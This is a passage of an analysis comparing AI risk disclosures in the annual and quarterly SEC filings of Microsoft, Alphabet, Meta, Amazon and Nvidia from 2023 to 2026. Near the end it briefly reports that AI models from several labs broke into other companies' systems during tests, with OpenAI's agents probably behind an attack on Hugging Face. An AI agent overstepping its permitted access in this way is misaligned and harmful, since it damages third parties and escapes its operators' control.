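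Other parts of Meta's risk factor closely match Alphabet's paragraph on competition. Both companies warn that others "may have (or in the future may obtain) patents" that could interfere with their AI products. They filed two days apart, so neither is likely to have copied the other's annual report. The shared wording more likely came from an earlier filing or from lawyers' standard text.

### What other people do with Meta's models

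Near the end of the page, Meta says it makes AI technology available to third parties under "open source, commercial, and non-commercial license agreements" and "may not have insight into, or control over" what they do. The Microsoft and Alphabet factors have no similar passage. Meta does not name the technology, but the description fits its Llama language models, which developers can download and run on their own computers.

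That "may" is so cautious that it misleads readers about how downloads work. When someone runs a copy of a model on a private machine, Meta cannot see the questions and answers or take the copy back. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for abuse and close accounts. This difference may explain why Meta wrote such a passage and the other two did not.

Meta goes on to say that it "cannot guarantee that third parties will not use such AI technologies for improper purposes". Its examples are:

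- spreading illegal, inaccurate, defamatory or harmful content
- infringing or misappropriating intellectual property
- furthering bias or discrimination
- "cybersecurity attacks"
- violating data privacy
- "other activities that threaten people's safety or well-being on- or offline"
- developing competing technologies

This is a direct warning of misuse, though Meta never uses the word. The mention of cyberattacks is especially clear. In Meta's list of general AI risks, "cybersecurity" could refer to hackers attacking Meta's own systems, but here the attackers are people using Meta's models, and the victims could be anyone. Neither Microsoft nor Alphabet said this about its own models in its AI risk factor.

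It is much less clear how much harm Meta had in mind. A threat to "people's safety" could mean a stalker using a model to write menacing messages, or a group using one to plan an attack that kills thousands. Meta doesn't mention weapons or mass casualties, and it lists rival products alongside danger to life. It doesn't rank the items, so an investor cannot tell whether Meta thought the worst cases were realistic or just wanted a phrase broad enough to include them.

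Meta says it may reduce the risk with technical measures and licence terms, but that it cannot guarantee these will work. The licence terms are probably the weaker protection, since a person planning a crime has little reason to comply with them. Meta adds that improper use could damage its business, reputation or financial results, or expose it to legal liability.

In this passage, Meta uses "control" to mean control over customers. A search for the word could wrongly turn up the passage as a warning that a model might act against the wishes of whoever is running it.

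### From a fault to a financial loss

Most of the three companies' AI warnings describe the same sequence of events. First, something goes wrong with the AI or someone misuses it. Then the public objects, a regulator investigates or an injured person sues. Finally, the company loses money or customers. Some warnings skip the second step, but few leave out the third.

| Company | What goes wrong | What follows | Where the chain stops |
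|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A user impersonates someone with the help of AI | Not stated | Microsoft's reputation or user engagement suffers |
| Alphabet | AI tools have unintended consequences or uses | Effects on human rights, privacy or jobs; then claims, lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny | Alphabet's business and operating results suffer |
| Meta | A third party uses a Meta model for a cyberattack | Not stated | Meta's business, reputation or results suffer, or it becomes liable |

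Microsoft does not say what happens to the person impersonated in its example, nor does Meta say what happens to the victim of the cyberattack. Alphabet mentions effects on other people, but only as a possible cause of lawsuits.

Part of this is unavoidable, since Item 105 requires companies to explain how a risk affects them, and a risk factor that described only the harm to victims would not comply. But companies can still be specific about what goes wrong. Meta named cyberattacks and then described its own possible losses. Microsoft and Alphabet could have been as specific about the misuse of their own models without changing the form of the warning.

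The pattern works badly for two kinds of harm, the first being harm that nobody traces to the company. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to write fraudulent messages, the victims will probably never learn which model it was, so they won't know which developer to sue or boycott. Such harm could be widespread and still cost the developer almost nothing.

The other is harm on a very large scale. A chain that ends in "reputational harm" could start with one defamed person or with an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals. None of the three companies says in its AI factor how severity or likelihood varies from one danger to another. A company could reply that investors only need to know that the risk exists, since nobody can put a figure on it, but an investor would need to know both to decide whether a risk matters.

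Government action can also be the middle step. On October 17, 2023 the US government announced additional export controls, covering advanced chips among other things, and NVIDIA (2023) reported the announcement to investors in an 8-K, the form companies use for important news between their regular reports. Officials restricted sales in advance because they were concerned about what foreign buyers might do with powerful computing, and they did not have to show that an Nvidia chip had injured anyone. Fear of misuse can therefore reduce a chip designer's revenue before any misuse occurs. The announcement was also an actual event, whereas the other companies' AI risk factors described possible lawsuits and damaged reputations.

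Elsewhere in the same reports, the companies described things that had already gone wrong. Microsoft described attacks in early 2021 on its Exchange email servers. Alphabet said of security failures and disclosures of user data that "such incidents have occurred in the past". Meta mentioned a developer's misuse of user data, which it had announced in 2018. In their AI risk factors, however, the companies described harm only as a possibility and mentioned no past incidents. They may not have had one large enough to be material.

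### The 2023 reports by type of harm

Unless marked "elsewhere", the entries in the table below come from the AI risk factors in the reports of Microsoft (page 29), Alphabet (page 16) and Meta (page 22). None of the three factors contains the words "misuse", "autonomous" or "catastrophic". "Control" appears only in Meta's, where it refers to third parties, equipment and export controls.

| | Microsoft, fiscal 2023 (filed July 27, 2023) | Alphabet, 2023 (filed January 31, 2024) | Meta, 2023 (filed February 2, 2024) |
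|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the warning | A risk factor of its own | A risk factor of its own; the older sentence also remains in another factor | A risk factor of its own |
| Flawed output | Named: flawed algorithms and training methods, biased data, harmful content | Named: inaccuracies, discrimination, harmful content | Named: inaccuracy, misinformation, bias, toxicity, harmful content |
| Misuse | Not named; "unintended usage" could include it. Elsewhere: impersonation using AI | Not named; unintended "uses" could include it. Elsewhere: "new avenues of abuse for bad actors" | Named: "improper purposes", including cyberattacks and threats to people's safety |
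| Autonomous action | Not named; products "not working as intended" could include it | Not named; "failures" could include it | Not named; "other complications" could include it |
| Loss of control | Not named; only the same general phrase could include it | Not named; only the same general word could include it | Not named; only the same general phrase could include it |
| Catastrophic harm | Not named; harm to "society" has no stated limit | Not named; "broad effects on society" has no stated limit | Not named; threats to "safety or well-being" have no stated limit |

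## Reports on 2024 and 2025: agents, minors and export limits

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta kept their AI risk factors after 2023, with small changes in wording. Microsoft added a clause on AI agents, Alphabet added a reference to protecting minors, and Meta added one to deepfakes. Alphabet made its most important changes in other risk factors, which by February 2026 described AI-assisted attacks and lawsuits about AI in the present tense. Nvidia's warning about misuse differs from the others because the loss it describes comes from governments restricting Nvidia's sales for fear of misuse.

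The Microsoft comparison uses only the reports filed on July 27, 2023 and July 30, 2025, so wording described as new may have first appeared in July 2024. The Alphabet comparison is year by year. The comparison of Meta's risk factors ends with the report on 2024, filed on January 30, 2025.

### Microsoft's clause on agents

In 2023 Microsoft wrote that "human review of certain outputs may be required". In its fiscal 2025 report, it extended the sentence to "inputs and outputs" and to "agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". The word "autonomous" did not appear in any form in its AI risk factors of July 2022 or July 2023.

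The sentence is strange for a risk factor because it describes no harm. Microsoft states the agents' ability as a fact ("can") and the need for human review as a possibility ("may"). It does not say who might require the review, which could be a regulator, a cautious customer or Microsoft's own engineers. An investor would probably read the sentence as a warning about cost, since customers buy agents to save labour and an agent that needs a person watching it saves less.

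Review also offers less protection against an agent's mistakes than against a chatbot's. Someone who checks a chatbot's draft email can delete it if it is wrong. Unless an agent has to ask before it sends an email, pays an invoice or wipes a folder, the reviewer can only find out afterwards what went wrong. Microsoft does not distinguish between review before an action and review after it. The new word "inputs" may refer to hidden instructions in the documents that an agent reads, since Microsoft had warned in 2023 that generative AI could open new ways to attack its systems, but the sentence is too short to be sure.

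None of this is a warning about loss of control. Microsoft assumes that a person can review what the system does, and it doesn't describe what would happen if that review failed. The closest wording is the older phrase about products "not working as intended", which could equally describe an ordinary software bug.

Microsoft writes more about agents where it describes its business than where it describes its risks. On pages 4 to 7, it lists "Microsoft 365 Copilot and agents" among its investments and ties the growth of its office software partly to "agentic scenarios". It also sells agentic AI in its Dynamics line of business applications and offers customers a platform, Azure AI Foundry, for building their own agents. Item 1 is meant for products, but since Microsoft mentions agents there four times, it could devote more than one clause to what might go wrong with them.

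Microsoft's AI risk factor still ends with a sentence that begins "if we enable or offer AI solutions that have unintended consequences". Microsoft had been offering AI for years by July 2025, so the "if" must apply to the consequences, not the offering. Investors can learn from the sentence that unintended consequences are possible, but not whether any had occurred.

The same sentence covers AI products that are "contrary to our responsible AI policies and practices". Such a product could work as designed and break no law but still violate rules that Microsoft set for itself. Microsoft does not explain how it would discover the violation or whether it would withdraw the product.

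Several smaller edits concern accuracy and law. Microsoft now warns that both training data and AI-generated content may be "inaccurate", and the heading covers "deployment" as well as development and use. It replaced the phrase about "challenges associated with innovative technologies", which Alphabet's report shared, with a description of legal risk from intellectual property, data privacy and other claims over "AI training and outputs". It also added a warning about "rising divergence globally" in how to address AI's effects. For example, a company could sell the same assistant in Brussels and Washington, and one government could demand a safeguard that the other dislikes.

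### Alphabet's edits, year by year

Alphabet's report on 2024, filed on February 5, 2025, changed less than its report on 2025, filed in February 2026. The table below lists the differences in Item 1A that relate to harm from AI.

| Subject | Report on 2024 | Report on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risks | "AI-related efforts" | "AI-enabled products and services" |
| List of harms | Adds violation of rights of publicity to the 2023 list | Also adds "minor protection" |
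| Failures that testing misses | May not identify or resolve all of them | The same |
| Abuse of Alphabet's AI features | "new avenues of abuse for bad actors" | "increased potential for misuse and abuse" |
| Attackers who use AI | "may further increase" Alphabet's exposure | The same, and attacks "increasingly use AI" |
| Lawsuits about AI | Alphabet "may" face them | AI is also among the subjects of current claims |
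| Laws on advanced models | A 2023 executive order with an uncertain future | Frontier model laws in California and New York |

Rights of publicity are a person's rights over the commercial use of their name, face or voice. By the time Alphabet added them to its list, image and voice generators had made it easy to imitate a celebrity. Elsewhere in the report, the company noted that federal and state lawmakers were addressing "deepfakes". The new item therefore corresponds fairly closely to a known legal problem.

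"Minor protection" probably came about in the same way. In its report on 2024, Alphabet wrote that legislators were "increasingly focused" on child safety online. A year later, it wrote that "new regulations apply", including restrictions on what minors may see or use. It also added "issues in delivering age-appropriate experiences to minors" to the things that have damaged or might damage its brands.

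The AI risk factor itself does not explain the two words, so a reader cannot tell whether Alphabet meant a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, a tool that makes sexual images of children, or a fine for poor age checks. The possible harm to a child differs greatly among these, and only the last is mainly a problem for Alphabet.

Alphabet's language about minors became milder in one place. In the report on 2024, the risk factor on problematic content listed "activities that threaten the safety and/or well-being of our users, including minors". The report on 2025 refers instead to fraud, deceptive information and "content inappropriate for minors". The earlier wording could cover physical danger to a child, while the later wording covers a child seeing unsuitable content. Alphabet still mentions threats to people's safety in its risk factor on abuse of its platforms (page 16), but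 does not connect them to AI or children.

### The failures Alphabet expects to miss

In both years, Alphabet repeated its admission that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, changing only "and/or" to "and".

The products that the sentence covers have changed. In the business section of its report on 2025, Alphabet says that all 15 of its products with at least half a billion users run on its Gemini models, and that seven of those products have two billion users. It describes Gemini 3 as its most capable version yet of "agentic and generative coding technologies". A fault that testing misses could now reach far more people than in 2023, and could involve software that takes actions as well as answering questions.

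Alphabet's risk factors do not discuss AI agents, which Microsoft's cover in a thin clause. Item 1A (pages 9 to 23) does not contain the word "agentic", or "agent" in the sense of an AI system. Alphabet may consider agents covered by its broader references to "failures" and "unintended consequences". That is legally defensible, but investors could not tell from this wording that the technology had changed.

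### From "bad actors" to "misuse and abuse"

The clearest new reference to misuse is on page 15 of Alphabet's report on 2025, outside the AI risk factor. Until then Alphabet had warned of "new avenues of abuse for bad actors". It now warns of "new instances of problematic content and increased potential for misuse and abuse".

Without the reference to bad actors, the sentence covers ordinary users who do something harmful out of carelessness or curiosity, and the "problematic content" need not involve anyone with bad intentions. Alphabet also uses the word "misuse" about AI, which it had not done in the equivalent sentence a year earlier. But the new sentence is vaguer about who does what to whom, because "bad actors" implied an adversary.

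As in 2023, the risk factor is mostly about spam and similar abuses, and the losses it describes are to Alphabet's reputation and usage. The phrase is broad enough to include AI helping someone make a biological weapon, which researchers worry about, but nothing here suggests that Alphabet had this in mind.

Alphabet writes about cyberattacks in more detail. In its report on 2023, it described AI features as a weak point that attackers might exploit. In its report on 2024, it added that outsiders might use AI to break into its systems or other people's, for example by impersonating senior managers to deceive employees. An attacker can, for instance, clone a manager's voice and ask an employee for a password.

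A year later, Alphabet added a few words to an older list of threats such as viruses and phishing, and it now says that security attacks "increasingly use AI". Alphabet still uses "may" in the longer passage on impersonation, so the same page describes the danger as both a current trend and a possibility.

Alphabet does not say in either passage whose AI the attackers use. It could be Gemini, a rival's model or one that the attackers downloaded. Alphabet describes itself mainly as a target, whereas Meta's 2023 report acknowledged that criminals might use Meta's own models for cyberattacks.

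Alphabet also mentions attacks on "telecommunications and other critical infrastructure" in the 2025 report, which it had not done the year before. Such attacks could harm many people at once, but Alphabet does not connect them to AI and discusses how they might affect its own systems or those of other parties.

### Lawsuits and laws about advanced models

Alphabet's 2025 report lists AI among the subjects of claims, investigations and other proceedings that the company currently faces. The 2024 report's list did not include AI. Both reports also say separately that Alphabet "may" face claims over AI training, development and commercialisation.

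Alphabet does not name an AI case in that passage or say what any claimant has suffered. Many of the claims could be about copyright, which involves no physical danger. Alphabet added "other tort and nuisance theories" and claims about product design to the same list, which plaintiffs can use when they say a service has injured people. It doesn't link those additions to AI.

Alphabet also changed its section on regulation. In the report on 2024, it said the future of the White House's 2023 executive order on AI was uncertain. In the report on 2025, it described a federal government that "prioritizes deregulation" and state legislatures that considered more than 1,000 AI bills in one year. It also listed Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam as countries that had enacted or were considering AI rules.

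Alphabet's risk section comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers when it discusses two of the state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Alphabet says that each "imposes safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models". It calls its own generative models "frontier" models on page 10, which implies that these laws concern Alphabet.

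The California law addresses what it calls catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. Alphabet tells investors that the law exists and that AI laws can bring penalties, but doesn't mention the danger that the law addresses. It handled the executive order in 2023 the same way. An investor would need to know what worried the legislators to judge whether more such laws are coming, though a lawyer could fairly say that Item 1A is for risks to Alphabet and that the cost of complying is one of them.

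### Shortages and long contracts

Alphabet devoted more and more of its risk section to the commercial side of AI. In the 2025 report, it put its risk factor on new investments ahead of the one on competition, reversing the previous year's order. It also added discussion of leases of computing capacity and "large, long-duration commercial agreements". Alphabet writes that it may be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" if a customer or supplier fails to meet its obligations. The report also added a risk factor on Alphabet's ability to borrow and manage its debts.

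Three pages later, Alphabet describes the opposite problem. It says that energy for AI computing is scarce worldwide, that few suppliers can make specialised AI chips, and that a failure to secure capacity in time "would limit our ability to train models and serve Cloud customers". Both warnings can be right, because a company that signs long contracts to avoid a shortage is more exposed if demand falls.

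Microsoft gives similar warnings in its fiscal 2025 report. It lists power and water among the things its data centres could run short of, and says competitors' use of the same suppliers could affect the capacity available to it. Microsoft had already told investors in 2023 that AI features increased the demands on its data centres.

These passages show how specific a risk factor can be. Alphabet names the scarce resource, explains why it is scarce, and says what the company could not do without it. It gives no comparable explanation for "minor protection" or "misuse and abuse". The rules do not require this difference in detail. Companies know their power contracts well and can estimate what a shortage would cost, while harm from AI is harder to predict, and a detailed description of it might also be awkward for a company if quoted in court.

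Alphabet says one external effect of AI has already happened. In the business section of its report on 2024, it called the future environmental impact of AI "complex and difficult to predict". In the risk factors a year later, it wrote that AI's energy and water needs had already made it harder to cut emissions. Alphabet attributes the environmental harm to AI but presents it as a difficulty for its own climate programme.

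### Meta: deepfakes, phishing and superintelligence

Meta changed little in its AI risk factor for 2024 (pages 20 and 21 of the report). In its general list of risks from generative AI, it added deepfakes to the item on misinformation and included consumer protection as a new item.

Meta expanded "cybersecurity attacks" to include "spear phishing attacks" in its passage on what other people might do with the models it releases. These are fraudulent messages written for a particular victim, often with personal details that make them convincing. A language model can write thousands of them at almost no cost. The example makes the warning easier to understand, but it is one of the milder things an attacker might do with AI. Meta did not change the phrase about activities that threaten "people's safety or well-being".

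Meta's risk factors begin with a two-page summary meant to give investors the main points. In the 2023 report, the summary did not mention AI. In the 2024 report, it mentioned AI only once, in the name of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which Meta listed with its other regulatory burdens.

On January 28, 2026, Meta announced its annual results with a statement from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world" (Meta, 2026). This was a much more ambitious goal than image tools and chatbots. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for an AI system that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Many people who worry about losing control of AI worry most about superintelligence, because people might be unable to stop or correct a system that can outthink them.

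By adding "personal" to "superintelligence", Meta uses the word to describe a product it aims to build, something like a very capable assistant for each user. The same announcement linked part of Meta's rising spending to a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

It would be unfair to judge Meta's risk disclosures by a results announcement that doesn't mention danger. The next quarter's announcement was closer to a risk disclosure, because it ended with the usual paragraph on what could make forecasts wrong. There, Meta (2026) listed its AI initiatives with other new ventures and product changes. As in the 2023 and 2024 risk factors, AI was presented as a project that might disappoint. The announcements do not show whether Meta also described superintelligence as a danger in the 10-K it filed on January 29, 2026.

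### Amazon spreads AI across its risk factors

In its report on 2025, filed in February 2026, Amazon mentions AI in Item 1A under at least eight subjects:

- competition
- investments that it may not recover
- claims that it has infringed intellectual property
- the supply of chips
- public perception
- regulation
- litigation
- security

All eight could lead to a loss for Amazon. Some could begin with harm to someone else. For example, a person injured by an AI system might sue, or the public might turn against AI after an accident. But the first four are ordinary business risks for a company that rents out computing power and designs chips, and they would exist even if AI never hurt anybody.

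Amazon's risk factor on product liability does not mention AI, though one might expect it to, because product liability covers when a seller must pay for injuries or property damage. The factor was written for a retailer, whose risks include faulty batteries and contaminated food, and courts have not fully settled when software counts as a product. Amazon could reply that its warning about litigation already covers injuries caused by AI. Even so, an investor would not learn from the product liability factor that Amazon sells AI systems that could injure people.

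### Misuse as a threat to Nvidia's sales

In its report on fiscal 2025, filed on February 26, 2025, Nvidia warned that concern about the misuse of AI leads governments to restrict products used to train and run AI models. Customers then cannot buy or use some of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia loses sales. The company repeated the warning in its report on fiscal 2026, filed a year later.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta described losses that would follow an incident, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, whereas Nvidia can lose money when officials try to prevent an incident. The US export controls of October 2023 were an earlier example.

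They did so again in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, even though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia said the government had cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. Few of the other AI risks in these companies' reports had yet led to a loss that investors could look up.

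The size of that loss makes Nvidia's warning more concrete than the others, but not a better guide to how dangerous misuse is. Nvidia's sales depend on how worried governments are, so it could lose billions over a groundless fear and nothing over a real attack that nobody traced to its chips. The warning also doesn't specify which misuse officials have in mind, and military use by a rival state raises different questions from a criminal's use of a chatbot.

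Alphabet's 2025 report lists export controls with tariffs, natural disasters and armed conflicts as things that might interrupt the company's supplies or services, and says they could limit demand for its products abroad. It doesn't explain why governments impose the controls.

### Five words that rarely appear

The table shows the results of a search for "catastrophic", "existential", "loss of control", "weapons" and "autonomous", a rough check on whether severe dangers appear under their usual names. The search covered all of Alphabet's Item 1A for 2025 but only the AI risk factor for Microsoft's fiscal 2025, so the results are not evidence about the rest of Microsoft's risk section or the 2025 reports of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

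| Term | Microsoft, AI risk factor | Alphabet, Item 1A |
|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic" | None | None |
| "existential" | None | None |
| "loss of control" | None | None |
| "weapons" | None | None |
| "autonomous" | One, as "autonomously", about AI agents | None |

In its description of the business, outside Item 1A, Alphabet twice calls Waymo's driving service "fully autonomous". Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a human driver, so a mistake by the AI system could kill someone directly. Yet Alphabet does not name Waymo in Item 1A. It refers there to "transportation" as one of several investments that face strong competition and may not succeed. Alphabet also mentions claims over personal injury and over health and safety, which would cover a crash, but does not link them to Waymo.

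The presence of one of these words can be as misleading as its absence. Meta's summary of its risks for 2024 contains the phrase "catastrophic events", but in a line about maintaining its technical infrastructure and avoiding service disruptions, where the danger is to Meta's computers.

### The position after the 2025 reports

The next table uses the same categories as the tables for 2022 and 2023. Entries come from each company's AI risk factor unless marked "elsewhere". The Meta column gives the company's wording as of January 30, 2025. The table omits Amazon and Nvidia because the passages discussed above cover too few of the categories.

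| | Microsoft, fiscal 2025 (filed July 30, 2025) | Alphabet, 2025 (filed February 2026) | Meta, 2024 (filed January 30, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Named: flawed algorithms and training methods, biased or inaccurate data, harmful content | Named: inaccuracies, discrimination, harmful content | Named: inaccuracy, misinformation, deepfakes, bias, harmful content |
| Misuse | Not named; "unintended usage" could include it | Not named; unintended "uses" could include it. Elsewhere: "misuse and abuse", and attackers who use AI | Named: "improper purposes", including spear phishing and threats to people's safety |
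| Autonomous action | Named as an ability of agents, with no harm described | Not named; "failures" could include it | Not named; "other complications" could include it |
| Loss of control | Not named; products "not working as intended" could include it | Not named; only the same general word could include it | Not named; only the same general phrase could include it |
| Catastrophic harm | Not named; harm to "society" has no stated limit | Not named; "broad effects on society" has no stated limit | Not named; threats to "safety or well-being" have no stated limit |

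## Filings in 2026: harms that have already happened

In its 10-K for fiscal 2026, filed on July 29, 2026, Microsoft told investors that its AI products had already had unintended consequences. A year earlier, it had said only that such consequences could hurt the company "if" they occurred. Between July and September 2026, the public also learned that AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into other companies' systems during tests. These events make it possible to check how much companies revise their risk factors after a risk materializes.

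The comparison of Microsoft's wording covers Item 1A from its start on page 14 to the end of the AI risk factor on page 22, and parts of two earlier 10-Qs. The Alphabet comparison covers all of Item 1A in the 10-Q for the quarter to June 2026. Neither comparison shows how Meta, Amazon or Nvidia updated their risk factors during the year.

### From "if" to "we have experienced"

Microsoft still repeats its risk factors at length every quarter, so its edits can be dated to within a few months. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to December 2025, filed on January 28, has the same AI risk factor as the 10-Q for the quarter to March. Both contain some wording that was not in the fiscal 2025 report. The other changes came in July. The table gives the older wording and the last of these filings that contains it.

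| Subject | Older wording | Last used in | Fiscal 2026 10-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops the AI | "Microsoft or others, including our strategic partner, OpenAI" | 10-Q to March 2026 | "Microsoft or third parties" |
| General warning | AI has risks "that could affect its adoption" | 10-Q to March 2026 | The growing scale and adoption of AI "amplifies challenges" |
| Defects | "AI algorithms or training methodologies may be flawed" | 10-Q to March 2026 | "Our AI models and the methodologies used to train them may be flawed" |
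| Incidents | Harm to "individuals, customers, or society" | Still in use | The same |
| Companion AI | No sentence | Fiscal 2025 10-K | Users may become dependent in a way "that is harmful" |
| Source of legal claims | "AI training and outputs" | Fiscal 2025 10-K | "AI training, outputs, and system behavior" |
| Unwanted outcomes | "If we enable or offer AI solutions that have unintended consequences" | 10-Q to March 2026 | "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" them |

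Microsoft has almost reversed its general warning about AI. It used to warn that problems with AI would put customers off and hurt its business, and it now warns that the problems grow as more people use AI. It also cut a sentence about a future in which AI makes customers more productive, which was out of place in a risk factor.

The change from "AI algorithms" to "our AI models" makes Microsoft sound more responsible for the defects, but it may also narrow the warning. The old sentence plainly covered flaws in OpenAI's models, while the new one covers them only if "our" includes models that Microsoft licenses.

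The most important change is in the last row. Microsoft now says it has experienced "instances" of its AI products having unintended consequences, of customers or partners using or customising them in unforeseen ways, and of the products operating "in a manner inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". It says it expects more. Alphabet had told investors since its report on 2023 that some failures "may" get past its testing, but Microsoft is now describing problems that have already happened.

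Microsoft doesn't say how many instances there were, when they happened, which products were involved or who was harmed. An "instance" could be a chatbot that insulted someone or an agent that deleted a customer's records. Microsoft is much more specific in the risk factor on cyberattacks a few pages earlier, where it says that an attacker linked to a foreign state broke into an old test account in late November 2023, read Microsoft email accounts and used what it found there to reach source code. Microsoft had already reported that attack in an 8-K, and it presumably thought none of the AI instances important enough to report that way.

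Microsoft still used the word "if" in its 10-Q for the quarter to March. The company had been selling AI products for years, so the first instances probably occurred before that report, not in the few months between it and the 10-K. The conditional wording was not necessarily misleading, if the failures were too small to matter to investors. But readers of the earlier reports would have been wrong to take "if" as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

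The new sentence also doesn't prove that 2026 was a worse year than 2025. Microsoft rewrote other parts of Item 1A in the same report. The March 10-Q has a risk factor whose heading warns about outages, and the 10-K replaces it with one about failing to build enough infrastructure. Lawyers doing a general rewrite would have had a good opportunity to remove a conditional that a shareholder might later quote in court.

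### The note at the start of Item 1A

Microsoft opens Item 1A with a note that references to past events are "by way of example only" and are neither "a complete listing" nor "a representation as to whether or not such matters have occurred in the past". Lawyers began recommending a similar disclaimer after the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Alphabet.

The note fits poorly with the new sentence on AI, which is a direct statement about the past and gives no example for the note to qualify. Read literally together, they would mean that Microsoft has experienced these outcomes but makes no representation that they occurred. A court would probably give the specific sentence more weight than the general note. Readers can reasonably do the same, and accept that AI products have had unwanted outcomes without assuming anything about how many there were or how serious they were.

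Microsoft also describes the statements in Item 1A as its "beliefs and opinions" about what could affect it in the future. That description may help the company in a lawsuit, because opinions are harder to prove false than facts, but it doesn't fit the phrase "we have experienced," which states a fact about the past.

### Dependence on companion AI

By January 2026 Microsoft had added a warning that "companion or highly-personalized AI systems" may lead to harmful "over-reliance or dependence by users". A companion system is a chatbot that people talk to for company, often for months, and it may remember what they tell it.

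The warning does not fit the categories of flawed output, misuse or a system's own actions. A user who means no harm can gradually stop seeing friends even though an AI companion gives accurate answers and takes no action of its own. The product may even do harm because it is good at what it was designed to do. The warning therefore resembles Microsoft's 2018 warning about AI that works properly but that people find objectionable, except that the harm now falls on the user.

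The sentence is also unusual because it leaves Microsoft's own losses to the next sentence, whereas most of the AI warnings in these five companies' reports go on to mention a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. It doesn't indicate how bad the dependence might be, so it could cover anything from too many evenings spent chatting to a suicide.

New legislation may explain why Microsoft added this warning. In the same January report, Microsoft listed "AI companions" among the subjects of AI regulation, together with "frontier model safety", digital replicas and transparency. As with Alphabet's words about protecting minors, the new wording about a specific harm appears close to a new legal duty. Microsoft also tells investors that governments regulate frontier model safety, but it doesn't explain what could be unsafe about a frontier model.

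The January report's discussion of children covered only new duties to check ages and provide parental controls. In the July 10-K, Microsoft added that "conversational or emotionally engaging AI systems" may pose "distinct risks for children and adolescents" (page 21). The rest of the passage is about the penalties Microsoft could face for breaking the rules.

### "System behavior" as a source of claims

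In fiscal 2025 Microsoft attributed its legal risk to "AI training and outputs". A novelist whose books a developer copied might bring a claim over training, and a person defamed in a chatbot's answer might bring one over outputs. By January 2026 the company had added "system behavior" to its list of sources of legal risk.

The addition makes most sense for agents. If an agent pays the wrong invoice or shares a private file, the customer is complaining about what the system did, even if everything it wrote was correct. The phrase could also cover how a companion chatbot treats a lonely user. Microsoft doesn't define the phrase, but it lists product liability in the same sentence, which suggests its lawyers are thinking about injured users as well as copyright holders.

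In July, Microsoft similarly says that its AI products have operated in a way that broke its own policies. In its fiscal 2025 filing, it referred to AI products that "are contrary to" those policies, which could describe a product that should never have gone on sale. The new verb, "operate", emphasizes what a product does once people are using it.

This is still some way from loss of control, and Microsoft still doesn't say what would happen if human oversight of an agent failed.

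### Misuse, and attackers who use AI

Microsoft's clearest statement on misuse is on page 16, five pages before the AI risk factor. The company says that "customers, users, or malicious actors" may misuse its cloud and AI products for "unintended, fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful purposes", and that its efforts to stop them may fail. The AI risk factor does not contain the word "misuse", and neither did the 2022, 2023 and 2025 versions.

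The sentence is in a slightly odd place, at the end of a risk factor about whether Microsoft can win customers and make money from cloud and AI products, after a list that includes pricing and compatibility with smartphones. Microsoft names damage to its reputation, scrutiny from regulators and disruption of its services as possible consequences, but does not mention the person who was defrauded.

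The sentence also covers misuse that doesn't involve AI, such as renting ordinary Azure servers to send spam. Meta's warning about its downloadable models is still more useful because it includes examples, such as cyberattacks and threats to people's safety. But Microsoft does say outright that some of those misusing its products may be malicious, whereas in its AI risk factor it mentions only "unforeseen" uses.

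The section on cyberattacks has changed considerably since 2023, when Microsoft described AI mainly as a weak point that attackers might exploit. It now says in the present tense that attackers themselves use AI. They use it to write malicious code, look for targets automatically and find flaws faster, which reduces the time Microsoft has to respond. It mentions three further problems:

- Attackers may use AI to work out, from a security update, which flaw the update repairs, and then attack customers who have not installed it.
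- Code written by AI may contain errors that leave Microsoft's own products open to attack.
- "Autonomous or semi-autonomous agents" inside its systems, or inside those of other companies, may give attackers new ways in.

These sentences are among the most informative about AI danger in any of the reports because they explain how the harm would happen. Microsoft also comes closest here to describing large-scale harm. In the same paragraph as its warning about AI-assisted attackers, it says that cyber incidents can have "cascading impacts" that spread with increasing speed through its own networks and those of its customers. It does not say that AI would cause these cascades, or whose AI the attackers use.

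The terms "catastrophic", "existential", "loss of control" and "weapons" do not appear between page 14 and the end of the AI risk factor. "Autonomous" appears in the passage about agents as an entry point for attackers, and "autonomously" appears in the sentence on human review.

### OpenAI's place in the new report

Until the March 10-Q, Microsoft named OpenAI in its AI risk factor as a developer of the AI it sells. In the July 10-K, it instead names OpenAI on page 17, in a risk factor about acquisitions and alliances. Microsoft says there that it has "limited ability to control or influence" companies with which it has such arrangements. It warns that it may fail to "realize the anticipated benefits", but a partner's unsafe model could do more damage than that.

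Microsoft removed the name at about the time of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Microsoft filed its 10-K nine days later. But the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Microsoft had other reasons to avoid singling out one supplier, since it also says in the 10-K that it competes with frontier model developers that are its partners.

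The name "Hugging Face" does not appear between page 14 and the end of the AI risk factor. Microsoft was not the victim and did not run the agents, so it had no obvious duty to describe the attack, but it did have a financial interest in OpenAI, which ran the agents. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March, it held about 27 percent of OpenAI and had paid in $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion. It accounts for the stake under the equity method, so OpenAI's gains and losses affect Microsoft's reported profit.

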